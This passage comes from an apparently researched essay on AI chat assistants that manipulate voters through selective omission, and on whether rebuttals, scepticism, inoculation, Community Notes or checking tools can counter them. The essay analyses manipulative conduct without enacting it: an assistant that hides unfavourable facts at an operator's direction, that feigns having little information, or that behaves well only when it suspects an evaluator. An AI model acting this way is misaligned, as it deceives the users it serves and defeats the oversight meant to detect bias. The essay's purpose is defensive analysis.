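The correcting AI also had access to exactly what each person had heard, but someone from the "yes" campaign won't have the voter's transcript or the operator's instructions. The correction targeted false claims, so it would do little about true statements that mislead by omission. Supplying the missing facts requires knowledge of the ballot measure as well as the conversation.

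The fourth study gives another reason corrections might not reach people. Costello and colleagues asked participants, before and after talking to the AI, to write an imaginary social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would have posted in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

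So people were often willing to believe a theory that they wouldn't repeat in public. This reluctance should slow the theory's spread, which is probably the best news in the study. But it also means that friends may never hear about the belief and so can't object to it, and it makes public posts a poor place to look for the effects that Tadepalli says are missing.

### When the rebuttal comes later

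The correction in those studies came within minutes. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a second team (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs that people had picked up in ordinary life some days before. They recruited Americans who held conspiratorial views about two recent events. The first experiment, with 472 people, took place 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 people, took place 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

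The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that tried to reduce their belief in their own theory, read a list of the known facts about the event, or talk to an AI about something irrelevant. Compared with the irrelevant chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump attack and 7.5 points after the Kirk assassination. That is less than the drop of about 12 points with older theories, but the participants had not heard that anyone had deceived them, and in the Trump case almost nothing was known about the gunman. In that case, the AI relied less on evidence and more often urged people to wait for more information and asked what would change their minds.

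The debunking conversation lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so reading the list lowered belief by only about one point more than an irrelevant chat. This counts against the earlier idea that a leaflet from the "yes" campaign could give the voter most of what he needs. The AI judges in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments gained most of the benefit of debate just from reading the case for the other answer, but people who already suspect a cover-up may need someone to answer their particular reasons for suspecting it. The list wasn't written to do that, however, and a leaflet that argued directly against common theories might have worked better.

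Costello and colleagues also checked whether the effect lasted, with mixed results. About two months after the first attack, another gunman hid on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking conversation were about half as likely as the others to think that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, the researchers followed up about a month after the conversations and asked about an attack on a church in Michigan. They found no difference in beliefs about the attack, although people in the debunking group were 3.3 points less inclined towards conspiracy theories in general. The researchers did not test in either follow-up whether people had gone back to their original theory.

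These experiments show that a rebuttal can still work after several days. They don't show whether an immediate rebuttal would work better, because none of them varied the delay. They also don't show how well a rebuttal works when the misleading source was an AI the person trusts, since the participants could have picked up their theories anywhere.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) tested how a delay between competing political campaign messages changes their effect. Messages received together tended to cancel out. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A late rebuttal may therefore have an advantage over one that arrives during the conversation.

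Relying on a later rebuttal has two problems. First, it tended not to change the opinions of people who had thought hard about the first message as they received it. A long conversation in which the voter explains his views and gets answers may encourage that kind of thinking. Second, the advantage goes to whoever speaks last, who could be the manipulator. The operator of a chat assistant can wait until the evening before the vote, or repeat its case after every rebuttal.

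### What the opponent can still put right

Premise 1 doesn't require the honest opponent to reply during the conversation. If a later rebuttal works on people who receive it, keeping the opponent out of the chat only gains the manipulator time. The voter who talks to his assistant three weeks before the election can still hear the case for the ballot measure from somebody else, and the assistant's effect on him will be fading anyway. For beliefs like his, premise 2 matters much less than it first appears, and the argument depends mainly on whether someone delivers a rebuttal.

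Premise 2 still holds when the person acts before the rebuttal arrives. A voter who learns about the unsafe bridge after voting can't take the vote back. A customer who has sent money to a fraudster may fully accept that it was a fraud and still never get the money back. People who signed the petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments gave their names and email addresses within minutes of starting to talk with the AI.

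People may not reverse a choice even when they can. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most people kept their book even after learning which books the assistant had been promoting. They may have found new reasons for the choice after making it. If so, a correction would need to address reasons that the manipulator never gave them.

Relationships are harder to restore than opinions. Suppose the politician in Rushing's story dismisses his adviser and learns a year later that the accusation was false. He can apologise, but the adviser may have another job by then and not want to come back. The politician will also have spent that year without the person most likely to tell him that his AI was wrong.

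## Whether listeners can protect themselves by discounting one-sided argument

If a voter discounted what his assistant told him by the right amount, he wouldn't need anyone to rebut it. Premise 3, that the people targeted have no adequate substitute for an honest opponent, would then be false. Economists have studied this possibility for more than forty years, mostly with salesmen and buyers in mind. They found that in the simplest case, suspicion alone is enough to protect the buyer.

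### Why silence can give a seller away

Suppose products come in five equally common grades of quality, from 1 to 5. Each seller knows her product's grade and can either prove it or say nothing. A seller with a 5 will prove it, because buyers would otherwise lump her product in with worse ones. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, and that silent sellers average 2.5. Sellers with a 4 or a 3 can beat that average by proving their grade, so they do. That leaves grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 prove their grade too. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and buyers can treat silence as proof of the lowest grade.

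Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal each one but can't misreport it, perhaps because of a truth-in-advertising law. He can also be vague, for example by claiming that the product "meets or exceeds" some standard. The buyer assumes that anything he leaves out is unfavourable. Concealment then gains him nothing, so he discloses everything that matters to her decision.

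In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker who hears from one interested party also needs to hear from its rivals. A decision-maker who reasons strategically and is well informed about the subject and the speakers' interests may not need to. For other listeners, competition between speakers is not generally enough, but it can make up for a lack of knowledge and suspicion if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. A naive listener therefore needs a second speaker who wants the first to fail. The zero-sum reward in debate is meant to create that motive, which a hand-picked opponent lacks.

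### Three pieces out of ten

The buyer's protection depends on three assumptions.

1. She knows what the speaker wants her to believe.
2. She knows what evidence the speaker could have shown.
3. She can check that the evidence is genuine.

Milgrom points out that his model takes the last assumption to an extreme. The buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", so she can always detect concealment.

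In the earlier example, ten pieces of evidence bear on a claim, and each favours it with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A naive listener who sees three favourable pieces goes from 50% to 77%. Suppose instead that she knows the speaker has all ten pieces, has room for only three, and will pick favourable ones if he can. The three pieces then tell her only that at least three of the ten are favourable. The probability of that is 0.988 if the claim is true and 0.833 if it is false, so

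odds = 0.988 / 0.833 ≈ 1.19

and her confidence is about 54%. Milgrom has a version of this case too, in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman shows her the best ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those.

Suspicion protects the listener much better if the speaker has room for all ten pieces. If he shows only three favourable pieces, she can infer that the other seven count against the claim, and her confidence in the claim falls to 16%. He does better to show all four favourable pieces he has. She then infers that the other six are unfavourable and ends at 31%, where an honest opponent with all the evidence would have left her. A sceptic should therefore treat an omission as more damning in a long conversation than in a short text message. For example, an assistant that makes dozens of claims about a ballot measure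 had room to mention the unsafe bridge.

### What happens when she misjudges the speaker

The voter doesn't know that his assistant's operator wants a "no" vote. He may take the assistant for a neutral source that mentions whatever comes up first. The table shows how much a listener's conclusion depends on beliefs like this. A neutral speaker picks three of the ten pieces at random, and a persuader picks favourable ones. In every row, the listener sees the same three favourable pieces and reasons correctly from what she believes.

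| What the listener believes about the speaker | Her confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Certainly neutral | 77% |
| 10% likely to be a persuader, with ten pieces to choose from | 68% |
| 50% likely to be a persuader, with ten pieces to choose from | 57% |
| Certainly a persuader, with ten pieces to choose from | 54% |
| Certainly a persuader, with five pieces to choose from | 68% |
| Certainly a persuader, with twenty pieces to choose from | 50% |

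Even a slight suspicion helps, because seeing only favourable evidence is a reason to suspect the speaker more. The listener who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to about 42% after seeing the three pieces of evidence. But a manipulator can keep the listener's suspicion low by including a weak argument for the other side. People also don't reliably become suspicious on their own, as the misled participants in Costello and colleagues' study showed.

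The last three rows show what happens when the listener misjudges how much evidence the speaker has. A listener who thinks the assistant found only five relevant facts is impressed that three of them point the same way, while one who thinks it found twenty learns almost nothing. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves more generally that speakers do better when listeners believe they have less evidence, whatever they actually hold. The paper defines "less" precisely, in a way that also covers evidence of several different kinds. It connects this result to the "CSI effect", a finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they notice which tests the prosecutor didn't mention.

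By this reasoning, an AI model that has read much of the internet deserves more suspicion than almost any human speaker, because it could have found something to say for nearly any claim. A manipulator would therefore want the assistant to seem less informed than it is, perhaps by having it tell the voter that it could find only three sources on the measure.

Rappoport also lists ways other economists have shown that unravelling can fail. Disclosure may be burdensome, so silence could just mean that speaking wasn't worth the trouble. The listener may not be sure what evidence the speaker has, so silence could mean ignorance. Or different speakers may want to push her in different directions, and she can't tell which way to correct. The voter has this last problem if he suspects that his assistant is biased but doesn't know whether it favours "yes" or "no".

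If the listener can't check the evidence at all, the assistant can produce three favourable pieces for any claim, true or false. A perfect sceptic therefore ignores them and keeps her estimate that the claim is true at 50%, so she avoids being fooled but learns nothing about the claim.

### A judge who reasons perfectly and still convicts

A listener can satisfy all three assumptions and still be swayed the way the speaker wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must then report the result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% with a perfect one.

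The prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though she knows how the investigation works and he hides nothing from her. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. He designs an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts.

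Her errors don't increase overall. If she acquitted everyone, she would be wrong about the 30 guilty defendants, and now she is wrong about 30 innocent ones. All her mistakes now favour the prosecutor, and the investigation hasn't made her more accurate. Similarly, an operator couldn't make a voter who reasoned perfectly wrong more often on average, but could influence which mistakes the voter made.

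The prosecutor's advantage comes from choosing the investigation in advance. Kamenica's (2019) review of research on such models notes that the outcome is the same if the speaker publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides how much of it to reveal in verifiable form. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, does something similar by training its chatbots only on a candidate's own material. If a voter asked whether the chatbot was holding anything back, it could truthfully answer no, because the operator made the selection before the conversation began. However, a voter rarely knows how a campaign set up its chatbot, whereas the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The persuasion can therefore make the voter wrong more often, but not the judge.

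An opponent who can run tests of their own can undo the prosecutor's design. Suppose the defence commissions a test that identifies just one of the 30 guilty defendants. The judge convicts that one, but acquits the other 59 people the investigation pointed to, because 29 of them are guilty and 30 are innocent. The prosecutor can answer with another test and the defence with another, until the judge knows who is guilty. In a more general study of rival senders, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition doesn't always reveal more, but that it reveals at least as much as collusion when any one sender can add whatever further evidence is available. The voter's chat doesn't meet that condition, because the "yes" campaign can't add anything to it, even if it has the evidence.

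### How sceptical people are in practice

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling with 422 people in laboratories at New York University and Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or leave the report blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

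Senders left 35% of reports blank. They revealed 4s and 5s about 95% of the time but 2s only 43% of the time. Receivers who saw a blank guessed 2.16 on average, about 28% too high, so senders with low numbers were often right to keep quiet. These results contradict the theory, which predicts that only senders with a 1 would stay silent and that receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank.

These receivers partly corrected for silence. A strictly naive receiver, who drew no conclusion from it, would have guessed 3, the average of all the secret numbers. The true average behind a blank was about 1.7, so the receivers made roughly two-thirds of the correction they should have made. If people corrected for selection to the same degree in the ten-piece example, three favourable pieces would take them to about 62%, closer to the sceptic's 54% than to the naive listener's 77%. This is only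 an illustration, because the proportion may not carry over.

People guessed more accurately when the researchers revealed the number after every round. Their average guess after a blank fell to 1.43 in the last five rounds, close to the true average of 1.33. Without that feedback, guesses stayed between 2 and 2.2 after the first few rounds. Late in the session, the researchers showed people overall statistics on how often senders had revealed each number, but this didn't produce unravelling.

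Everyone played both sender and receiver, and many who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were too trusting as receivers. So knowing how to mislead by omission doesn't reliably make someone good at noticing it. Feedback didn't improve people's stated beliefs about what senders do. They seem to have lowered their guesses because they had been fooled, without working out why.

Results from other experiments differ on how sceptical people are. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) summarises earlier research as finding that receivers aren't sceptical enough about what they haven't been told. In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020), senders could be vague as well as silent, and behaviour was consistent with fairly sophisticated reasoning. The paper also notes that in one standard version of the theory, unravelling takes more steps of reasoning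 when there are more possible levels of quality. A ballot measure, which can be good or bad in many ways, should therefore be harder to reason about than a number from 1 to 5.

Scepticism is also easier in the laboratory than at home. Jin's receivers knew that the sender had the number and would profit from a high guess, and they could see the blank. In a chat, the assistant fills the space where the bridge's safety rating should have been with something else, so the voter sees no gap. His best remedy is probably to ask specific questions. If he asks what engineers have concluded about the bridges, an assistant that isn't allowed to lie must either tell him or visibly avoid the question, which is as informative as a blank. But he has to think of asking about engineers. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, judges who were free to question a dishonest consultant often failed because they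 didn't think of the right questions.

Selection can also vary from one listener to the next. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) models firms and campaigns that decide what to disclose after learning what each person cares about. Both sides can gain, because people hear about the things that matter to them. How much each side gains depends partly on competition and on whether people are wary of senders who collect personal data. A wary voter who knows that the assistant has profiled him as worried about road safety should be alarmed if it doesn't mention the subject, but a voter unaware of the profiling would have no such reason for alarm.

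### What general distrust costs

If the voter can't tell which sources deserve suspicion, he could suspect them all. Kokotajlo quotes a commenter called Benquo, who wondered whether accepting arguments on their merits already makes most people easier to exploit rather than more capable. He called the habit "a security vulnerability". Benquo suggested that people without filters they trust might reasonably dismiss elaborate arguments and ask only whether the speaker seems friendly, based on signs of group membership that are hard to fake. Wei Dai feared that people would be unable to join any discussion without risking having their values hijacked.

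Scott Alexander defends a limited form of this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He had read several rival accounts of ancient history and found each one convincing until he read the next. He concluded that in a field where he couldn't tell good arguments from bad, being convinced was weak evidence that a claim was true, and that he should stay with the experts' view. The policy has little downside when the experts are right and a mistake would do serious harm. For the voter, it would mean ignoring the assistant and following whatever source he trusted before. This works only if he has such a source and it covers the ballot measure.

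Scepticism also holds back true claims. Suppose the claim in the ten-piece example is true, with six pieces for it and four against. A listener who saw all ten would reach 69%. If an honest campaigner has room for only three and picks the best, the sceptic discounts them as if they came from a manipulator and reaches only 54%. With time to show all six favourable pieces, the campaigner could bring a sceptic who thought six was the limit to 79%, since false claims have that many only about one time in six. But more time doesn't help with people who have stopped listening, and they may be the ones who most need to hear the claim.

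Discounting one-sided argument also weakens honest rebuttals. In a study by Costello and colleagues, an AI persuaded many participants to doubt a conspiracy theory. A rule of never letting an AI change their minds would have prevented this. A misled person who comes to distrust everyone is harder to correct than one who still listens. So an operator who can't win the voter over can instead try to convince him that both sides lie, which would lead him to discount the "yes" campaign too.

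When listeners judge speakers by their friendliness instead of their arguments, a manipulator has to fake friendliness. The signs of group membership Benquo describes may be hard to fake in a small town, but a companion app can spend months learning how a user's friends talk and what they value. A listener who has stopped checking arguments may then be easier to influence than one who still does.

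### Doubting only what fails a check

Listeners would do better to doubt selectively. Lukas Finnveden calls this aim asymmetric persuasion in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wants AI's ability to persuade people of true things to be high relative to its ability to persuade them of anything at all. One route is research on supervising AI, which includes debate. People could become more sceptical of unsupported AI claims, but still accept a claim when the system has broken its argument into parts and they have spot-checked some of the parts.

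In Costello and colleagues' experiments, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at spreading conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at debunking them. This suggests that checking for accuracy, if someone could enforce it, would make persuasion favor the truth considerably more, although a model could still mislead people by choosing which facts to present.

Spot-checks don't catch that kind of selection. The voter could check every sentence his assistant wrote about the bridge repairs, find them all true, and still not know whether something important was left out. Milgrom's buyer can verify that nothing important is missing only because Milgrom assumes he can. The voter would need either a list of everything relevant or somebody with a reason to look for omissions. An honest opponent has that reason, so in this case selective doubt depends on having the opponent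 it was supposed to replace.

Forethought proposes tests that could detect omissions without an opponent in each chat. Independent evaluators could question people about a topic after they had discussed related matters with an AI. If they answered systematically worse than people who hadn't talked to it, the AI would probably be misleading them, even if everything it said was true. Evaluators could also ask the AI pairs of questions that differ only in whether the operator has a stake in the answer, and look for changes in tone, sources or willingness to answer. Voters could use the results to decide which assistants to distrust before using them. But evaluators would need access to the same assistant the public uses, and an operator that treats users differently could make the assistant behave well whenever it suspected an evaluator.

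Finnveden would also like laws that forbid paying a company to make its AI more favourable to the payer, and that stop an AI from telling different audiences directly contradictory things. He is more cautious about laws against false statements by AI, which could help if courts applied them only to blatant cases but could also be used to push a political agenda. Commercial incentives work against these aims. He notes that it is easier for a developer to measure whether a system persuaded someone than whether it persuaded them of something true.

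### Warnings, labels and inoculation

A simpler approach is to warn people, but the results so far are discouraging. Neither the advance notice in Lin and colleagues' election study nor the "Sponsored" label in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study protected people much. A study in *PNAS Nexus* found that labeling persuasive messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, even though people believed the labels.

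Disclosure theory suggests why an authorship label would have so little effect. A sceptic needs to know what the speaker wants and what the speaker could have shown, and can learn neither from the word "AI". The "Sponsored" label is stronger evidence that warnings have little effect, because shoppers could learn the seller's interest from it. Still, shoppers choosing a free book may have seen little reason to resist, and might have given the label more attention if they were choosing a loan.

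In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed a more ambitious method, inoculation, in which people build up resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, recounts the idea and its later history. The person first learns that somebody may attack her view, which motivates her to defend it. She then practises answering weakened versions of the attack. McGuire found that this worked better than giving people more reasons for what they already believed. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains confirmed that inoculation works in many contexts, and found that it also gives some protection against arguments the person hadn't practised on.

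Researchers have since tried this against online misinformation, under the name prebunking. In a field experiment that Komissarov describes, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos on manipulation techniques, such as emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. Viewers became significantly better at recognising manipulative content, at a cost of roughly $0.05 per view, which is far less than it costs to persuade a voter. But the experiment measured whether people could recognise a technique, which is easier than resisting it in the middle of a conversation.

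The videos also teach viewers to spot techniques that the voter's assistant doesn't use. It is polite, doesn't scapegoat anyone and persuades by supplying facts. A viewer trained to watch for emotional language might find its calm tone reassuring. A video about selective evidence would be closer to what the voter needs, and could teach him to ask what the assistant would have told him if it had been arguing for the opposite vote.

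Another limitation of McGuire's original method is that it protects the opinion a person already holds, whether or not that opinion is true. A campaign could inoculate its supporters against the honest case for the other side by showing them weak versions of it in advance. This is the same tactic as hand-picking an opponent, with an effect that lasts after the conversation ends.

Evidence on inoculation against AI is thin. Komissarov proposes teaching people about AI by letting them experience its failures, such as invented citations and flattering agreement. He reasons that people an AI has fooled should be more resistant than people who have only heard that AIs make mistakes. He says the proposal is untested with AI, and he supports it only with informal observations of his own students.

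*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) uses "inoculation" for a different process, in which one AI model identifies persuasion techniques in a text and another rewrites the text to remove them. The researchers tested this on existing synthetic texts, using automated measures of qualities such as sentiment, so the study doesn't show that anyone became harder to persuade. The models detected appeals to fear and authority fairly well but did badly on red herrings, where a writer changes the subject to distract the reader, often scoring below 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. What the voter's assistant does is closer to distraction than to an appeal to fear.

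Among methods tested on people, the round-by-round feedback in Jin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to teaching the right kind of suspicion. An equivalent for AI would let people talk to a persuasive assistant and show them after each conversation what it had left out. A school or an election office could run such sessions on old ballot measures, where the omitted facts are no longer in dispute. No one knows whether the lesson would carry over to a trusted assistant on a new subject. Jin and colleagues expect people to learn least in markets where they rarely buy, such as houses and cars, and the voter will decide on this ballot measure only once.

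## Whether a rebuttal can reach the people targeted

If listeners can't fully protect themselves, someone else has to give them the other side. Premise 4 is that outsiders can't do this where and when it matters. Whether that is true depends on reach, which is the share of the people targeted who see a rebuttal in time from a source they will listen to. Reaching someone takes four steps.

1. Somebody other than the target finds out what the manipulator is telling people.
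2. Somebody produces a rebuttal.
3. The target sees it before acting on the false belief.
4. The target takes it seriously.

Losses compound across the four steps. If 70% of the cases reaching each step got through it, the rebuttal would reach about 24% of the people targeted (0.7⁴). Corrections worked well in Costello and colleagues' experiments, where the researchers handled all four steps.

A private chat makes it hard, though not always impossible, to find out what the manipulator is saying. A campaign chatbot that answers any voter will also answer a reporter or a volunteer from the rival campaign. Its arguments may be predictable too. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an account by someone who has worked on several American elections, describes the same rumours about dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines returning every cycle with new locations. The "yes"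 campaign could likewise guess that its opponents will talk about the cost to households. It still couldn't tell which voters had heard that argument, so it would have to send its answer to everyone.

### Notes on public posts

Public posts are an easier case, because anyone can see them and object. On X, volunteers in the Community Notes programme write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X doesn't simply count the votes. As Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain in *The Making of Community Notes*, the software looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, it models each rating as

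rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

μ is the average rating, and i_u is how generous rater u tends to be. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that in practice runs roughly from left to right, so their product measures the support a note gets because it suits the rater's political side. i_n is the note's own helpfulness score, and X displays the note only if that score is high enough. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, the product accounts for most of the ratings and i_n stays low.

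When raters who usually disagree can't agree on a note, readers don't see it. Coleman defends this by saying that a correct note may inform nobody if people think it unfair, and may reduce trust in the whole system. X therefore leaves some posts without notes so that people will listen to the notes they do see.

Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed only 8.9% of the Community Notes that people wrote and 18.0% of those that AI systems wrote, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. For political notes, the figures were 5.7% and 15.8%.

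Many misleading posts never get a proposed note. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Among those that Grok judged inaccurate, 25.4% had a proposed note flagging them, and 27.5% of those had one on display. So 7.0% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate displayed a note flagging them.

Grok can misjudge a post, but the news-rating company NewsGuard got a similar figure without using Grok. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard checked 189 posts repeating false claims about the 2026 American midterm elections and found notes on 13 of them. One post, which presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County as proof of fraud, went more than seven months without a note and drew over 270,000 views.

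The lack of a visible note doesn't mean a post is accurate, though readers might take it that way. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), an AI model scored how misleading posts were on a scale from 0 to 1. Posts with a visible note averaged 0.732, and posts whose notes were still waiting for enough ratings or agreement averaged 0.716.

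When a note does appear, it is often late. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Delays can be longer in emergencies. After two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the popular false claims sampled for ISD's *The Trust Consensus Paradox* got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear.

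Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this delay limits the effect of notes in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared each post that received a visible note with a weighted mix of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Notes cut reposts by an average of 46.1% after they appeared, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life.

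| Time from post to visible note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in reposts over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Views measure reach better than reposts do, and notes reduced total views by only 5.5%. The study's averages imply that about 1.7 million of a noted post's 2.73 million views came before the note appeared. Other evidence on whether notes reduce sharing is conflicting. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that found notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but found no effect on engagement in a later analysis.

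These figures allow a rough estimate of how often readers on X see a correction. If 7% of false posts get a visible note and about 37% of a noted post's views come after the note appears, fewer than 3 in 100 views of false posts include a correction. The true share may be higher, because widely seen posts attract more raters and X has made the system faster since 2023. Even so, this estimate is for public posts, where everyone can see the claim and anyone can ask for a note.

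AI is helping Community Notes with both coverage and speed. The number of notes that reach readers each day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. On posts that both it and human writers addressed, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was submitting the first note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one.

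Two bottlenecks remain. X offers posts to AI writers only after users show some sign of doubt, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. By then, the median post is about three hours old under the loosest requirement and ten hours old under the strictest. People must still rate every note, and more than half of the notes without a verdict have fewer than the ten ratings they effectively need to appear.

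Raters in Li and Bakker's test rated the AI's notes more helpful than human ones, by about ten percentage points among centrists. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right, so AI may improve notes least for the people who are hardest to convince.

The growth of AI writing also changes who supplies the rebuttals. In early May, eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Miller and his co-authors, who work for the company that runs X, say the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June. The company therefore hosts the posts and writes about half of the notes that readers see. Volunteers still choose which notes appear, and the company has published the writer's code and the ratings, so outsiders can look for bias.

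Platforms could also notify people who saw a post before it got a note. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the systems on X, Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. X and Meta notify people who replied to, liked or reposted a post that later gets a note, but no platform notifies everyone who saw it. A late notification could still help anyone who hadn't yet acted on the false claim.

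None of this reaches the voter with the chat assistant. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* describes the company's version as covering "public, organic content", which excludes private messages and paid advertisements. Notes would otherwise suit his problem, which is missing context about the unsafe bridge. In R Street Institute's data, AI writers marked 80.3% of their notes as supplying missing context.

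Platforms are relying more on community notes. Meta has ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and is testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned the company of risks in repressive states, in some elections and during crises and conflicts.

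### A second opinion on the voter's own device

Software on the voter's device could read his chat with the assistant as it happened, so nobody else would need to find out what the assistant said. Before he votes, the software could point out that the assistant has mentioned only costs and give him the case for the measure.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several tools of this kind. One would attach notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet. Another would highlight rhetoric, such as selective quotation or a buried assumption, as someone reads. A third would show how reliable a speaker's past statements were. Forethought thinks early versions are mostly feasible with existing AI.

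The cost of checking per reader depends on how many people share it. Forethought estimates that checking a post costs between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Checking everything one person reads is more expensive. An hour of reading covers about 600 sentences, at 30 pages an hour and 20 sentences a page. If each sentence takes five AI calls of 1,000 tokens (small pieces of text), checking them all uses 3 million tokens, which would cost at least $1 and possibly more than $100. The voter would have to cover the full cost of checking his private chat, but the chat is short. Checking a quarter of an hour would cost him about 25 cents at the cheapest rate.

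Getting the people targeted to install such tools is harder. Forethought concedes that "most people won't care enough to proactively seek them out". In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) combined surveys with web browsing records and found that about 44% of Americans had visited an untrustworthy news site around the election. But people who had read a false article hardly ever read the fact-check of it, even though fact-checks were free. Someone who trusts the AI that is misleading him has little reason to install a tool against it.

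Chatbots have made checking easier. An X user can now ask Grok about a post in a few words, and the many posts in *Fact-check?* show that people do this. But someone has to doubt a claim before asking about it, and the person who most needs the answer may have no doubts. The voter might also ask the assistant that is persuading him.

Asking a chatbot may also reduce the help that other readers get. A note appears to everyone who later sees the post, while a chatbot's answer mainly helps the person who asked. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study which found that requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. In a second study, Renault and colleagues also found fewer notes but did not establish that Grok was the cause.

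A defensive tool can itself be used to manipulate people. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it and the tool keeps recommending itself. An organisation with an agenda could present such a tool as neutral. The voter would then be installing an opponent hand-picked by the organisation, and he would probably trust it more because he had installed it himself. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit, but an audit protects the voter only if he hears about the result or an app store acts on it.

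### Opposing arguments as a default

An AI company could build the tool into an assistant that people already use, so they wouldn't have to install it separately. Whenever someone asked about a contested issue, the assistant would add the strongest case for the other side. If Arnesen and colleagues' results with an AI judge also hold for people, this could provide much of the benefit of debate without a long exchange between two speakers.

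Showing an opposing case by default would be harmful if the assistant did it for every question. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate after hearing only a truthful consultant than after a debate, so adding an opposing case to a correct answer might mislead people who would otherwise have been right. The company would have to decide which questions are contested, and that decision would give it a lot of influence.

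A company also can't rely on a second AI to weigh the arguments, since debate helped AI judges in some experiments and made them worse in others. The user would still have to read both cases. If he found the second case annoying, he could skip it, turn it off or choose a more agreeable product.

The operator of the voter's assistant probably built it on another company's model and added instructions to argue for "no". To protect the voter, the model's developer would need a default that those instructions couldn't remove. GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' tests suggests this is possible, but an operator could switch to a more compliant model or retrain an open one. A developer would also lose customers if it made every campaign's chatbot argue for the rival.

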